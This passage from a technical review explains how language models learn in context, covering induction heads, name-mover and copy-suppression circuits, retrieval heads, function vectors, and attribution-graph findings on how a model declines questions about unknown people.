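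Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by behaviour, using a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. Random tokens rule out help from ordinary language statistics. An induction head must attend to the token that came next the first time (prefix matching) and raise its logit (copying). For a sequence of $s$ tokens followed by its repetition, Şahin and colleagues write the first property as

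$$\text{PrefixMatching}=\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}A_{s+i,\;i+1},$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention that the head pays from the second occurrence of token $i$ to the token that followed its first occurrence. A perfect induction head scores 1.

The circuit can continue a name that the model has started, but some other mechanism has to pick the name. When the model is about to write its first word, the last token of the prompt is a template marker, and nothing that follows an earlier marker leads the circuit to produce "Marta".

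### How much of in-context learning is induction?

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many points in their training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Loss is the negative natural log of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, measured in nats. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot contain induction heads, showed no such rise.

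Two things that happen together may share a cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that this could simply be when models learn to combine layers, which would make several mechanisms possible at once. To test the link, they changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it:

$$k_j\;\leftarrow\;\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}.$$

The model learns a value of $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they had without the change.

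The best evidence came from removing induction heads from trained models. In small models with only attention layers, this eliminated almost all in-context learning. For models that also have MLPs, Olsson and colleagues call the evidence "only suggestive", because MLPs and attention may produce in-context learning together, which makes the effect of ablating a head hard to interpret. They did no ablations on their largest models. Every model in practical use has MLPs, so this caveat applies to all of them.

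If nearly a third of tokens can be predicted from an earlier pair, a drop in average loss may mostly reflect copying, whatever else the model has learned. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed the measure using only positions where such copying would not give the right token, the sudden jump disappeared. Olsson and colleagues probably saw the model learning to copy, which is weak evidence about the rest of in-context learning.

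In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head scored 0.94 for prefix matching on random tokens, so it was an induction head by the strict definition. The team gave the model lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type, even when the words differed. Those lines contained the number it needed, but a literal match would not have found them.

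#### When a token has had several successors

Simple induction can make predictions worse. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and Olsson and colleagues found that their models became worse at predicting this "Potter" as induction heads formed.

In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied how models predict the next token when the same token has had different successors earlier in the prompt. They shuffled a few tokens into several fixed orders, or chunks, and joined the chunks at random, so that what followed a token depended on which chunk it was in. Models from the Qwen2.5 family learned to predict the sequences. When the team set the output of every induction head to zero, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models fell to chance and the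 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads made little difference.

Induction heads in early layers spread their attention over all the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Some in later layers attended to the one from the right kind of chunk. Early and late heads also differed on a sentence that mentioned San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, then the Alamo again, and ended at "San". A late induction head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model favoured "Antonio", while an early one hardly distinguished the two cities.

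The late heads rely on others that gather the preceding context. When Saanum and colleagues removed one of these from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to successors but mostly lost the ability to pick the right one. So a model can use context to select what to copy, but part of the selection happens outside the head that does the copying.

### Picking the name that occurs once

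A circuit in GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of GPT-2, shows how a model can choose a name before it begins to write it. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues ran 100,000 sentences of this kind through the model. It gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of them, and the average difference across all of them was 3.56.

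They worked backwards from the output with path patching, taking replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, and arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads. Its main steps are these:

1. **Detecting the duplicate.** At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write down where it was. Two induction heads do the same job by attending to the word after the first "John".
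2. **Inhibiting the repeated name.** At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) read this information from the second "John". They write it into the stream that the next group of heads uses for its queries, which turns those heads' attention away from "John".
3. **Moving the remaining name.** Also at "to", three name-mover heads now attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

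To test the last step, the team fed each name-mover head a range of names and checked which tokens it promoted most. The heads copied the names they were given. The input name was among a head's five most promoted tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The steps before it are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues altered the signals from the duplicate-token and induction heads to see what the S-inhibition heads take from them. Changing the position they indicated did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the names but keeping the positions did less than 8% as much. These heads pass on mostly a position in the prompt and very little about the word there. The copying account is right about where "Mary" comes from, but the model chose that name by a small computation over positions.

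The computation is also fairly crude. When the team added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. A rule like "choose the name that occurs once" wouldn't answer the bakery question, which requires comparing 1995 with the dates when two people took charge.

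The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when everything else was mean-ablated, but it is still incomplete. Removing all three name-mover heads from the model reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because at least eight backup heads took over the copying. A worst-case search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 logits apart, nearly as much as the original logit difference. The model could also do without almost any single MLP layer, but it failed without all the MLPs after the first, so the attention heads cannot do the task alone.

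### Heads that hold copying back

Wang and colleagues also found two heads that lowered the logit of the correct name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained that one of them, head 7 in layer 10, reduces predictions of words that have already appeared in the prompt. Given "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the sentence about Mary and John, the name-mover heads have already predicted "Mary", and the suppression head lowers that prediction too, even though it is correct.

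The head's weights fit this description. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. For 84.70%, the token it attends to is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything except these two behaviours from the head and ran the model on ordinary web text, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the predictions. They did not work out what determines how strongly the head suppresses a token in a given context.

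Copy suppression also accounts for some of the self-repair that makes ablations hard to interpret. If a researcher removes a copying head, the suppression heads subtract less from the logit, so it falls by less than that head's contribution. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the two suppression heads produced 39% of the compensation for the missing name-mover heads.

An attention head that suppresses copying is good evidence for the copying account, because suppression would be unnecessary unless earlier layers copied too readily. But the head is also a problem for the account, because a model that only copied would complete "All's fair in love and" with "love" instead of "war".

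#### Copying comes first in training

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found a stage of training when models get the names wrong for this reason. They used Pythia, a family of open models published with snapshots from throughout training. Early on, all three sizes they mainly studied preferred the repeated name. The 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name only 31.7% of the time after 2,000 steps, although it was steadily getting better at predicting ordinary text. Nine more training runs with different random seeds, starting weights or data orders all dropped below chance too.

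To find the cause, they picked out attention heads that seemed to be doing harm and, on separate prompts, replaced each head's output with its average over sentences in which no name was repeated. This raised the logit of the correct name relative to the repeated one by 0.80 in the model with 160 million parameters, 0.29 in the one with 410 million and 0.38 in the one with 1 billion. To test whether the heads were copying, they changed only what the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name. The name that the heads promoted changed to match.

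The head that later does most to lower the repeated name's score was almost inactive at this stage. In the smallest model, it gave 0.9% of its attention to the second mention at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin copied the finished head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. This raised the smallest model's accuracy to 68.7% and, across the three model sizes, closed between 35% and 68% of the gap in logit difference between the early and finished models.

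This is unusually direct evidence that copying affects a model's output, because copying is too strong for part of training. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops first. Larger Pythia models, GPT-2 and OLMo (another open model) show a similar reversal during training, but the explanation based on copying and suppression heads rests on the three Pythia models and one type of sentence.

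### Retrieval heads in long prompts

The studies described so far involved small models and short prompts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used models of up to 34 billion parameters and one larger mixture-of-experts model, with prompts of up to 50,000 tokens. In their needle-in-a-haystack test, they hid a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asked the model about it. One hidden sentence was a recommendation to spend a sunny day in San Francisco eating a sandwich in Dolores Park.

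They credited a head with copying a token if its strongest attention fell on a token of the needle and the model then produced that same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the ones that head $h$ copied, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head counted as a retrieval head if its average score over about 600 tests per model was at least 0.1. Only 3–6% of heads in each model met this threshold. Fine-tuned versions of a model had largely the same retrieval heads as the base version, which suggests that these heads come from the original training.

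Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads had much less effect. With some retrieval heads masked, a model might give only part of the answer, mentioning the sandwich but not the park. With more masked, it made up a fluent answer, such as going to the beach. On questions about recent news articles, which Mistral-7B-Instruct could not have seen in training, masking retrieval heads lowered the score by up to 23.1%. But masking had little effect when the same model answered benchmark questions without writing out its reasoning. Wu and colleagues presume that it was relying on knowledge in its weights.

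The set of active retrieval heads changes a good deal from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, scored every head at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads copied from the needle at any one step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at some point. Masking the heads active at the current step hurt performance far more than masking the same number of heads with high overall scores. The comparison is a little unfair, because Lin and colleagues chose the active heads by first running each step to see which ones attended to the correct token. Still, the changing set means that a short list of retrieval heads will understate how much copying a model does.

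Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to improve models by training each model to prefer its normal responses to those it gave with these heads masked. On a set of long-document tasks at 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 46.40 to 48.68 points, and its score for answering with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25. Masking random other heads instead raised the first score to 47.19, so part of that gain was not specific to retrieval heads. Qwen3 8B benefited less, and at the longest length, masking heads chosen at random from all heads, including retrieval heads, worked slightly better.

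All these results are limited by how the heads were chosen. The score counts a head only when the token it attends to is the token the model outputs, so it misses a head that attends to "Leeds" and helps to produce "United Kingdom". The needle test shows that copying heads are necessary for quoting, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary answer is quoted.

### Giving a model a copy button

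If induction heads exist in order to copy, a model with some other way of copying should need fewer of them. Godey and Artzi built such models. Alongside the usual final matrix, their copy-paste models have a second output that points at earlier positions in the text, and the probability of the next token $v$ mixes the two:

$$p(v)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}(v)+\lambda\sum_{\tau:\,x_\tau=v}\alpha(\tau),\qquad \lambda=c\,(1-s).$$

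Here $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction and $\alpha(\tau)$ is the weight on the token at position $\tau$. If a token occurs several times, its weights are added together. The model sets $c$, which enables copying, and $s$, which disables it again if nothing in the text is worth copying. Through ordinary next-token training, the model learns when to copy.

Godey and Artzi trained versions with up to 1.7 billion parameters. On a random sequence repeated once, totalling 128 tokens, the largest ordinary models used 13 to 15 induction heads and the copy-paste models used 4. The copy-paste models with full attention were also much better at the task. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 expected from uniform guessing.

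The copying account predicts the drop from about 14 induction heads to 4, and this is more than a correlation because the drop comes from changing how the models are built. But the new models also became better at predicting tokens that they did not copy. Godey and Artzi trace most of the improvement to training. In an ordinary model, the final matrix removes over 99% of the training signal's magnitude before it reaches the earlier layers, and the copying route lets more of the signal through. When they blocked the signal along that route, most of the benefit disappeared. Better benchmark scores for these models are therefore poor evidence that good responses consist mostly of copied text.

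### Words that are not in the prompt

Heads can copy only tokens that are in the prompt, so literal copying cannot explain "United Kingdom" in the bakery answer, any translation into a language the prompt doesn't use, or a country's capital when the prompt names only the country.

Defenders of the copying account reply that copying can be analogical. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that tracks the same sentence across English, French and German. As the model writes the German, the head attends to the words in the earlier versions that should come next. Its prefix-matching score on random tokens was 0.85, but its copying score was only 0.20, and it did not always directly raise the logit of the correct German word. They guess that later layers have to process its output first, and they say they cannot yet prove that induction heads copy by analogy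 in general. If later layers turn a French word into a German one, the head finds the word but does not translate it. Later research distinguishes token induction heads, which copy literally, from concept induction heads, which carry over meanings. The copying account differs less from its rival as the similarity between what a head reads and what the model writes becomes looser.

Şahin and colleagues tested whether a model needs strong copying to learn tasks of this kind. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text, but one got no training signal from the 31.7% of tokens it could have predicted by copying an earlier pair. By the end of training, that model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. A control model that got no signal from an equal number of randomly chosen tokens copied as well as the ordinary model at a comparison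 partway through training.

Both models then attempted 34 tasks whose answers were not in the question, such as naming the capital of Egypt after five examples with other countries. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the one with weakened copying 19.5%. In some tasks, however, the answer could appear among the examples by chance. When those cases were excluded, the ordinary model fell to 15.1%, while the other rose to 22.1%. Some of the ordinary model's apparent task learning was therefore copying from the examples.

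The experiment shows that a model can develop the ability to learn such tasks without the burst of induction heads that Olsson and colleagues took to be its source. It doesn't show that a model could learn them with no copying at all, because the second model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones. The models are also small, their scores are low, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each.

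## The transformation account: a task inferred from the prompt and applied to its content

Given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", a model can write "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. On the transformation account, the model infers the task "name the capital" and applies it to "Egypt". In 2023 two research groups separately found vectors that seem to encode such tasks. When they inserted a vector from a run with examples into a run without any, the model performed the task.

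### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring information about the task to the end of the prompt. They used five open models, from GPT-J with 6 billion parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion, and more than 40 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or its French translation. For opposites, the procedure runs as follows:

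1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, old:", and record what each head writes at the last position. Averaging over the prompts removes most of what is specific to particular words and keeps what the prompts have in common. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$ and the set of prompts $P_t$ for task $t$, the average is
$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}a_{\ell j}(p).$$
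2. Shuffle the answers, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, old:", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. Run the model on this prompt $\tilde p$, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:
$$\mathrm{effect}(\ell,j)=f(\tilde p\mid a_{\ell j}:=\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y].$$
3. Average this effect over all tasks and prompts, keep the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest effects, and add up their average outputs for the task:
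$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

The sum $v_t$ is the function vector. The same heads are used for every task, and only their outputs differ. Todd and colleagues used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2. At the last position, the ten GPT-J heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples ("cold", "short"), as induction heads would, but not all of them behave like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens. Yin and Steinhardt later selected heads by the same score, averaged over 37 tasks, and compared the effect of removing them with the effect of removing induction heads.

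### Adding the vector to a prompt without examples

The prompt "old:" doesn't indicate that the user wants an opposite. For prompts like this, Todd and colleagues added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way up the network. They did the same for prompts with shuffled answers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
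|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of the examples' benefit the vector can replace. On 34 other tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% accuracy and Llama 2 reached 74.2% with the vector and no examples. The choice of heads matters a great deal, since adding the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream instead of the sum over ten heads gave only 9.5%.

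The vector had much less effect in late layers. If it simply raised the scores of likely answers, it should work there too, so Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers computation in the layers that follow. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "When I think of the word X, it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of X within five tokens 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it. With the vector for capitals, GPT-J continued a sentence about the Netherlands with Amsterdam instead of tulips and windmills.

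Hendel and colleagues used the term "task vector" for the whole residual-stream vector at the arrow after the final query. A vector from the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" might already contain the answer "Yellow", so they replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and saved the vector at the arrow after it. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the vector at its arrow with the saved one. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy achieved with the examples. Without the replacement, the models reached 10–20%.

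They also tested prompts whose examples conflicted with the inserted vector. When the examples showed how to give the last item of a list and the vector came from prompts that asked for the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. When the examples used the past tense and the vector came from prompts for the "-ing" form, the model followed the vector 95% of the time. Inserting the vector also erased whatever the model had already gathered about the examples at that position. Only the later layers could still get information from the examples, but they mostly didn't use it to recover the original task.

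#### Choosing a word and changing it

Some function vectors combine by simple arithmetic. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", Todd and colleagues wanted the capital of the last country, so they computed

$$v_{\text{last, capital}}=v_{\text{last, copy}}+v_{\text{first, capital}}-v_{\text{first, copy}}.$$

With this vector and no examples, GPT-J was correct 60% of the time, compared with 32% with ten examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last item into French, where accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% with examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that where the arithmetic works, one mechanism may choose a word from the context while another transforms it. The model could answer the bakery question in the same way, with one process finding "Leeds" and another identifying its country.

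### Off-by-one addition

Models learn to produce capitals and opposites in training, but they have probably seen very little text in which 1+1=3, 2+2=5 and therefore 3+3=7. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on this kind of arithmetic, and all of them learned from examples to add the extra one. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples. In these tests the numbers ran up to 999 and the correct answer never appeared among the examples, so the models could not have copied it.

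To find out how Gemma 2 9B does this, Ye and colleagues used path patching with two prompts. One had the off-by-one examples, and the other had the same sums with ordinary answers. They took a head's output from the ordinary run, sent it along a chosen route in the off-by-one run, and measured how far the model moved from 7 back to 6:

$$r=\frac{F_{\text{patched}}-F_{\text{off-by-one}}}{F_{\text{off-by-one}}-F_{\text{ordinary}}},\qquad F=\mathrm{logit}(6)-\mathrm{logit}(7).$$

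A value of 0 means no effect, and −100% means a complete return to ordinary addition. Head 7 in layer 39 scored −27% by itself. Following the routes backwards from the output, Ye and colleagues arrived at three groups of heads and proposed this sequence:

1. At the "=" in "1+1=", early layers have already prepared the answer "2", but the next token is "3". At the "3", previous-token heads attend back to the "=" and record the discrepancy.
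2. At the last "=" in the prompt, function induction heads attend to the earlier answers, "3" and "5", pick up the recorded discrepancy, and write "+1".
3. Consolidation heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum, and the model outputs 7.

The layout resembles the induction circuit, but the later heads pass on the difference between the answers in the prompt and the correct answers. An ordinary induction head that attended to "3" and "5" would promote those two numbers instead.

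With 16 examples, Gemma was right 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from the ordinary run, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads in the same way made little difference.

The outputs of nine heads together amounted to adding one, which no single head did alone. To see what each head contributed, the team added its output to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", where the natural answer is 3. Head 7 in layer 39 raised the score of 4, the next number. A head in layer 32 raised every digit above 3, one in layer 28 lowered 2, and one in layer 24 lowered 3 itself.

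The same six heads also matter when a model has to shift multiple-choice answers by one letter, encode letters with a simple cipher, or add in base 8. The base-8 results show how limited the inferred task can be. When ordinary addition happened to give the right base-8 answer, Gemma gave that answer in 93 of 100 cases. When both digits needed correcting, it corrected both in only 16 of 100, and when only the last digit needed correcting, it made that correction in 14. Gemma had learned something like "sometimes add two" from the examples, but not when to do it.

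These heads are different from the ones Todd and colleagues found. In Llama 2 7B, Todd's heads are all below layer 20, while the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. Ye and colleagues suspect that late heads apply the inferred step when it has to follow another computation, here the ordinary sum. Their own tests show that the circuit is incomplete, and they do not claim that it works for functions other than shifts.

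### Rules about arbitrary words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task that requires almost no stored knowledge. A prompt might read "river lamp river, stone cloud stone, fork table", and the missing word is "fork". This is an ABA rule, in which the third word repeats the first; an ABB rule repeats the second word instead. They picked the words at random, so the meanings could not help. Llama 3 70B was correct 95% of the time after two examples.

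A simple induction head cannot solve this, because "table" has not occurred before. Yang and colleagues propose three stages, each with its own attention heads:

1. **Symbol abstraction**, in early layers. At the second "river", a head attends to the first one and writes down its place in the example (first item) more than the word itself.
2. **Symbolic induction**, in middle layers. At the end of the prompt, heads attend to the last word of each complete example and pick up these labels. From them they predict that the next word will also be a "first item".
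3. **Retrieval**, in later layers. Other heads use this prediction to attend to the first item of the unfinished example, "fork", and copy it.

To separate the label from the word, the researchers built pairs of prompts with different rules but the same answer. In one prompt the rule is ABA and the unfinished example is "fork table". In the other the rule is ABB and the unfinished example is "table fork". The answer to both is "fork", which is the first item in the ABA prompt and the second in the ABB prompt. The researchers then patched activations from the ABB run into the ABA run. If the activations represented the word, the answer would still be "fork". If they represented "repeat the second item", it would become "table". Patching the early and middle heads shifted the model towards "table". Activations from the retrieval heads instead carried the word itself, in a comparison that kept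 the rule and swapped the words.

When Yang and colleagues removed the top-scoring heads of any one group, the probability of the correct answer soon dropped to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all heads were gone. But the labels were not completely abstract, because the outputs of the early and middle heads contained some information about which words the prompt used.

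Heads' scores for symbolic induction correlated at 0.82 with their function-vector scores, but at only 0.13 with the prefix-matching scores used to identify ordinary induction heads. In this task, the function vector seems to determine where the model copies from. GPT-2's circuit for Mary and John was similarly divided between determining where to copy from and doing the copying. The transformation account explains how Llama selects "fork", although the model then produces the word by copying it.

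### Opposites in three languages

All these experiments gave the model worked examples. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead stated the task in words, asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They built an attribution graph for each prompt.

The three graphs had much the same structure. One group of features represented small size, and another represented the request for an opposite. Together they led to features for "large". Separate features tracked the language, using cues such as the style of the opening quotation mark, and helped select "big" or its French or Chinese equivalent. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

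Lindsey and colleagues then edited each part separately in the original model:

- **The operation.** They suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- **The word.** They replaced the features for small size with ones for heat, again from English. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
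- **The language.** They replaced the features that track the language, and the model gave the same answer in the new one.

This is good evidence for the transformation account, since literal copying cannot take an operation from an English prompt and apply it to a Chinese word. Lindsey and colleagues say that the features for opposites and synonyms can be understood as function vectors. These two groups of features don't point in opposite directions, even though they have opposite functions.

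Changing opposites to synonyms worked only once the activation reached about four times its normal level, and the main experiment used six times. More seriously, the graphs do not show how "small" becomes "large", because the features for opposites seem to act by changing where attention heads attend, and an attribution graph holds attention fixed. The evidence therefore shows that the operation is separate from the word, but not how the model carries it out. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

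The model's shared features for "large" often connect more strongly to English words than to French or Chinese ones, and French and Chinese answers depend more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output.

### Keeping a sentence while reversing its sentiment

Users often ask a model to change part of a text and leave the rest alone. *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) studies a small case of this. Given the prompt "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", the model should write something like "bad". The study covers GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.2 1B, with most of the detail on GPT-2.

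Two heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 attend to "good" and favour it over "bad". They make up most of what Nguyen and colleagues call the preservation mechanism. The transformation mechanism begins with head 5 in layer 7, which attends to "Negative" and brings that label to the last position. MLPs in layers 8 and 9 use the label to favour negative words. Other heads also attend to "good" but make "bad" more likely, probably because the right replacement depends on the original word.

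If the prompt ends with "Negative: This movie is not", the correct next word is "good" again. With this ending, the heads' effects mostly reversed. The preserving heads now helped and the replacing heads hurt, as expected if one group preserves a word and the other replaces it.

Nguyen and colleagues then had GPT-2 rewrite whole sentences from film reviews. When they amplified what head 5 in layer 7 reads from the sentiment label, the share of rewrites with the opposite sentiment rose from under 50% to over 90%, while the amount of changed text stayed within 10% of the unmodified model's. GPT-2 evidently had a mechanism for reversing sentiment, but it was often too weak to overcome preservation.

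In Pythia and Llama, attention heads played a larger part in the transformation, so it is too simple to say that attention preserves and MLPs transform. The prompts were also very simple, and large models already do this task well without help.

### Steering without a readable answer

A function vector for capitals might only be a list of capitals, in which case it would make "Cairo" more likely without representing any task. To check, researchers can multiply the vector by the model's final matrix and see which tokens score highest. They call this the logit lens when they apply it to activations in the middle of a network.

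Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J's vector for capitals decoded to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The vector for opposites decoded to words such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the one for French translation decoded to nonsense. They also built new vectors that matched each original's scores for its top 100 tokens. Using these instead of the originals lowered accuracy without examples from 48.2% to 4.8% for opposites and from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals. The original vectors therefore contain something beyond their most likely tokens, though for capitals the list of answers accounts for a good part of the effect.

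Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, made a much larger comparison, with 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf computed the vectors by a simpler method, subtracting the average activations on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with them. Each of the 72 combinations of task and model went through two tests. The first was whether adding the vector produced correct answers more than 10% of the time. The second was whether the logit lens, applied to the model's ordinary activations on prompts without examples, ranked the correct token among the top ten more than 10% of the time at any layer.

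Both tests succeeded in 58 combinations. In 10, steering worked but the lens could not find the answer, and in only 3 did the lens find the answer when steering failed. The most striking case was capitals in the Llama 3.1 8B base model, where, with one phrasing of the prompt, steering was 88% accurate but the lens found the answer only 5.6% of the time. Some vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy translated into fragments such as "deo" and "aber".

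The missing answers might be present in a form that the final matrix cannot decode. Nadaf therefore trained a small neural network as a probe, with a control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed. The probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. It seemed to succeed on the colours of objects in every model, but so did the control, because a probe can do well by guessing common colours.

The 88% and 5.6% are not really comparable. Without examples or a vector, this Llama model named the right capital only 8% of the time, so it is unsurprising that its activations contained no readable answer. Nadaf also applied the lens after steering and still found the answer at most 7.8% of the time. But steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens test counted only the next token. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token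 scores, so a reading of 7.8% there would mean that the answer usually came at least one token later, not that the model produced it without ever representing it. The fragments are better evidence because they come from the vector itself.

#### Does the vector represent the task?

A vector could encode "name the capital" without containing the name of any capital, so unreadable vectors are compatible with the transformation account. They count against the idea that every function vector is a list of likely answers. Nadaf goes further and calls the vectors "computational instructions", but steering alone cannot show that a model normally uses them. The best evidence that models do use them comes from Todd and colleagues, who chose heads whose normal outputs, when restored, helped the model answer correctly on prompts with shuffled answers.

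If a model had one representation per task, that representation should be similar across prompt formats. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal when they come from different input formats. Other heads represent the concept more consistently, but they are not the ones that drive performance. This seems to count against the idea that a function vector is the abstract task, although different directions can have the same effect. Nadaf's vectors mostly transferred well between eight phrasings of a task, and the alignment between two vectors barely predicted whether they would transfer.

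It is also unclear how much inference goes into making the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, which would make it closer to a blended example than to a rule. The model also does not seem to keep a usable vector available throughout the prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors tended to work only when they were taken from the colon just before an answer. In the same experiments, they did not work at all on Gemma 3 without examples.

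Some tasks may not fit into one vector. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often." With vectors, GPT-J picked out the negative word with about 90% accuracy and Qwen with about 80%. Accuracy was only 0 to 50% for identifying the part of the sentence that "not" applies to. The test included only sentences that the model handled correctly when given ten examples, so the examples provided something that the vector did not. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that answers of several words may be harder to trigger with a vector, or that the models have a weak grasp of what a negation covers. Either problem could arise in an ordinary chat request, which usually needs an answer longer than one word and often depends on how the words in a sentence relate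 to each other.

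## The early-selection account: type and content settled before the first word

In most function-vector experiments, the model produces a single word. A chat response is usually longer, and producing one also involves choosing whether to answer, how much to write and what to conclude. According to the early-selection account, the model's activations already encode some of these choices when it finishes processing the prompt. Researchers know most about the choice of whether to answer.

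### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model did not recognise. Without the chat template, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same question in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a person.

The attribution graph for the first token of the apology shows two groups of features with opposing effects. Features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport, while a group that the team labelled "can't answer" pushes it more strongly towards apologising. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate the "can't answer" group directly, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that group, and they also seem to become active whenever a name appears.

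When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive. Features specific to Jordan activated others that represent known people and known answers, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features. On this evidence, Haiku refuses questions about a person by default and answers when recognition of the name suppresses that refusal.

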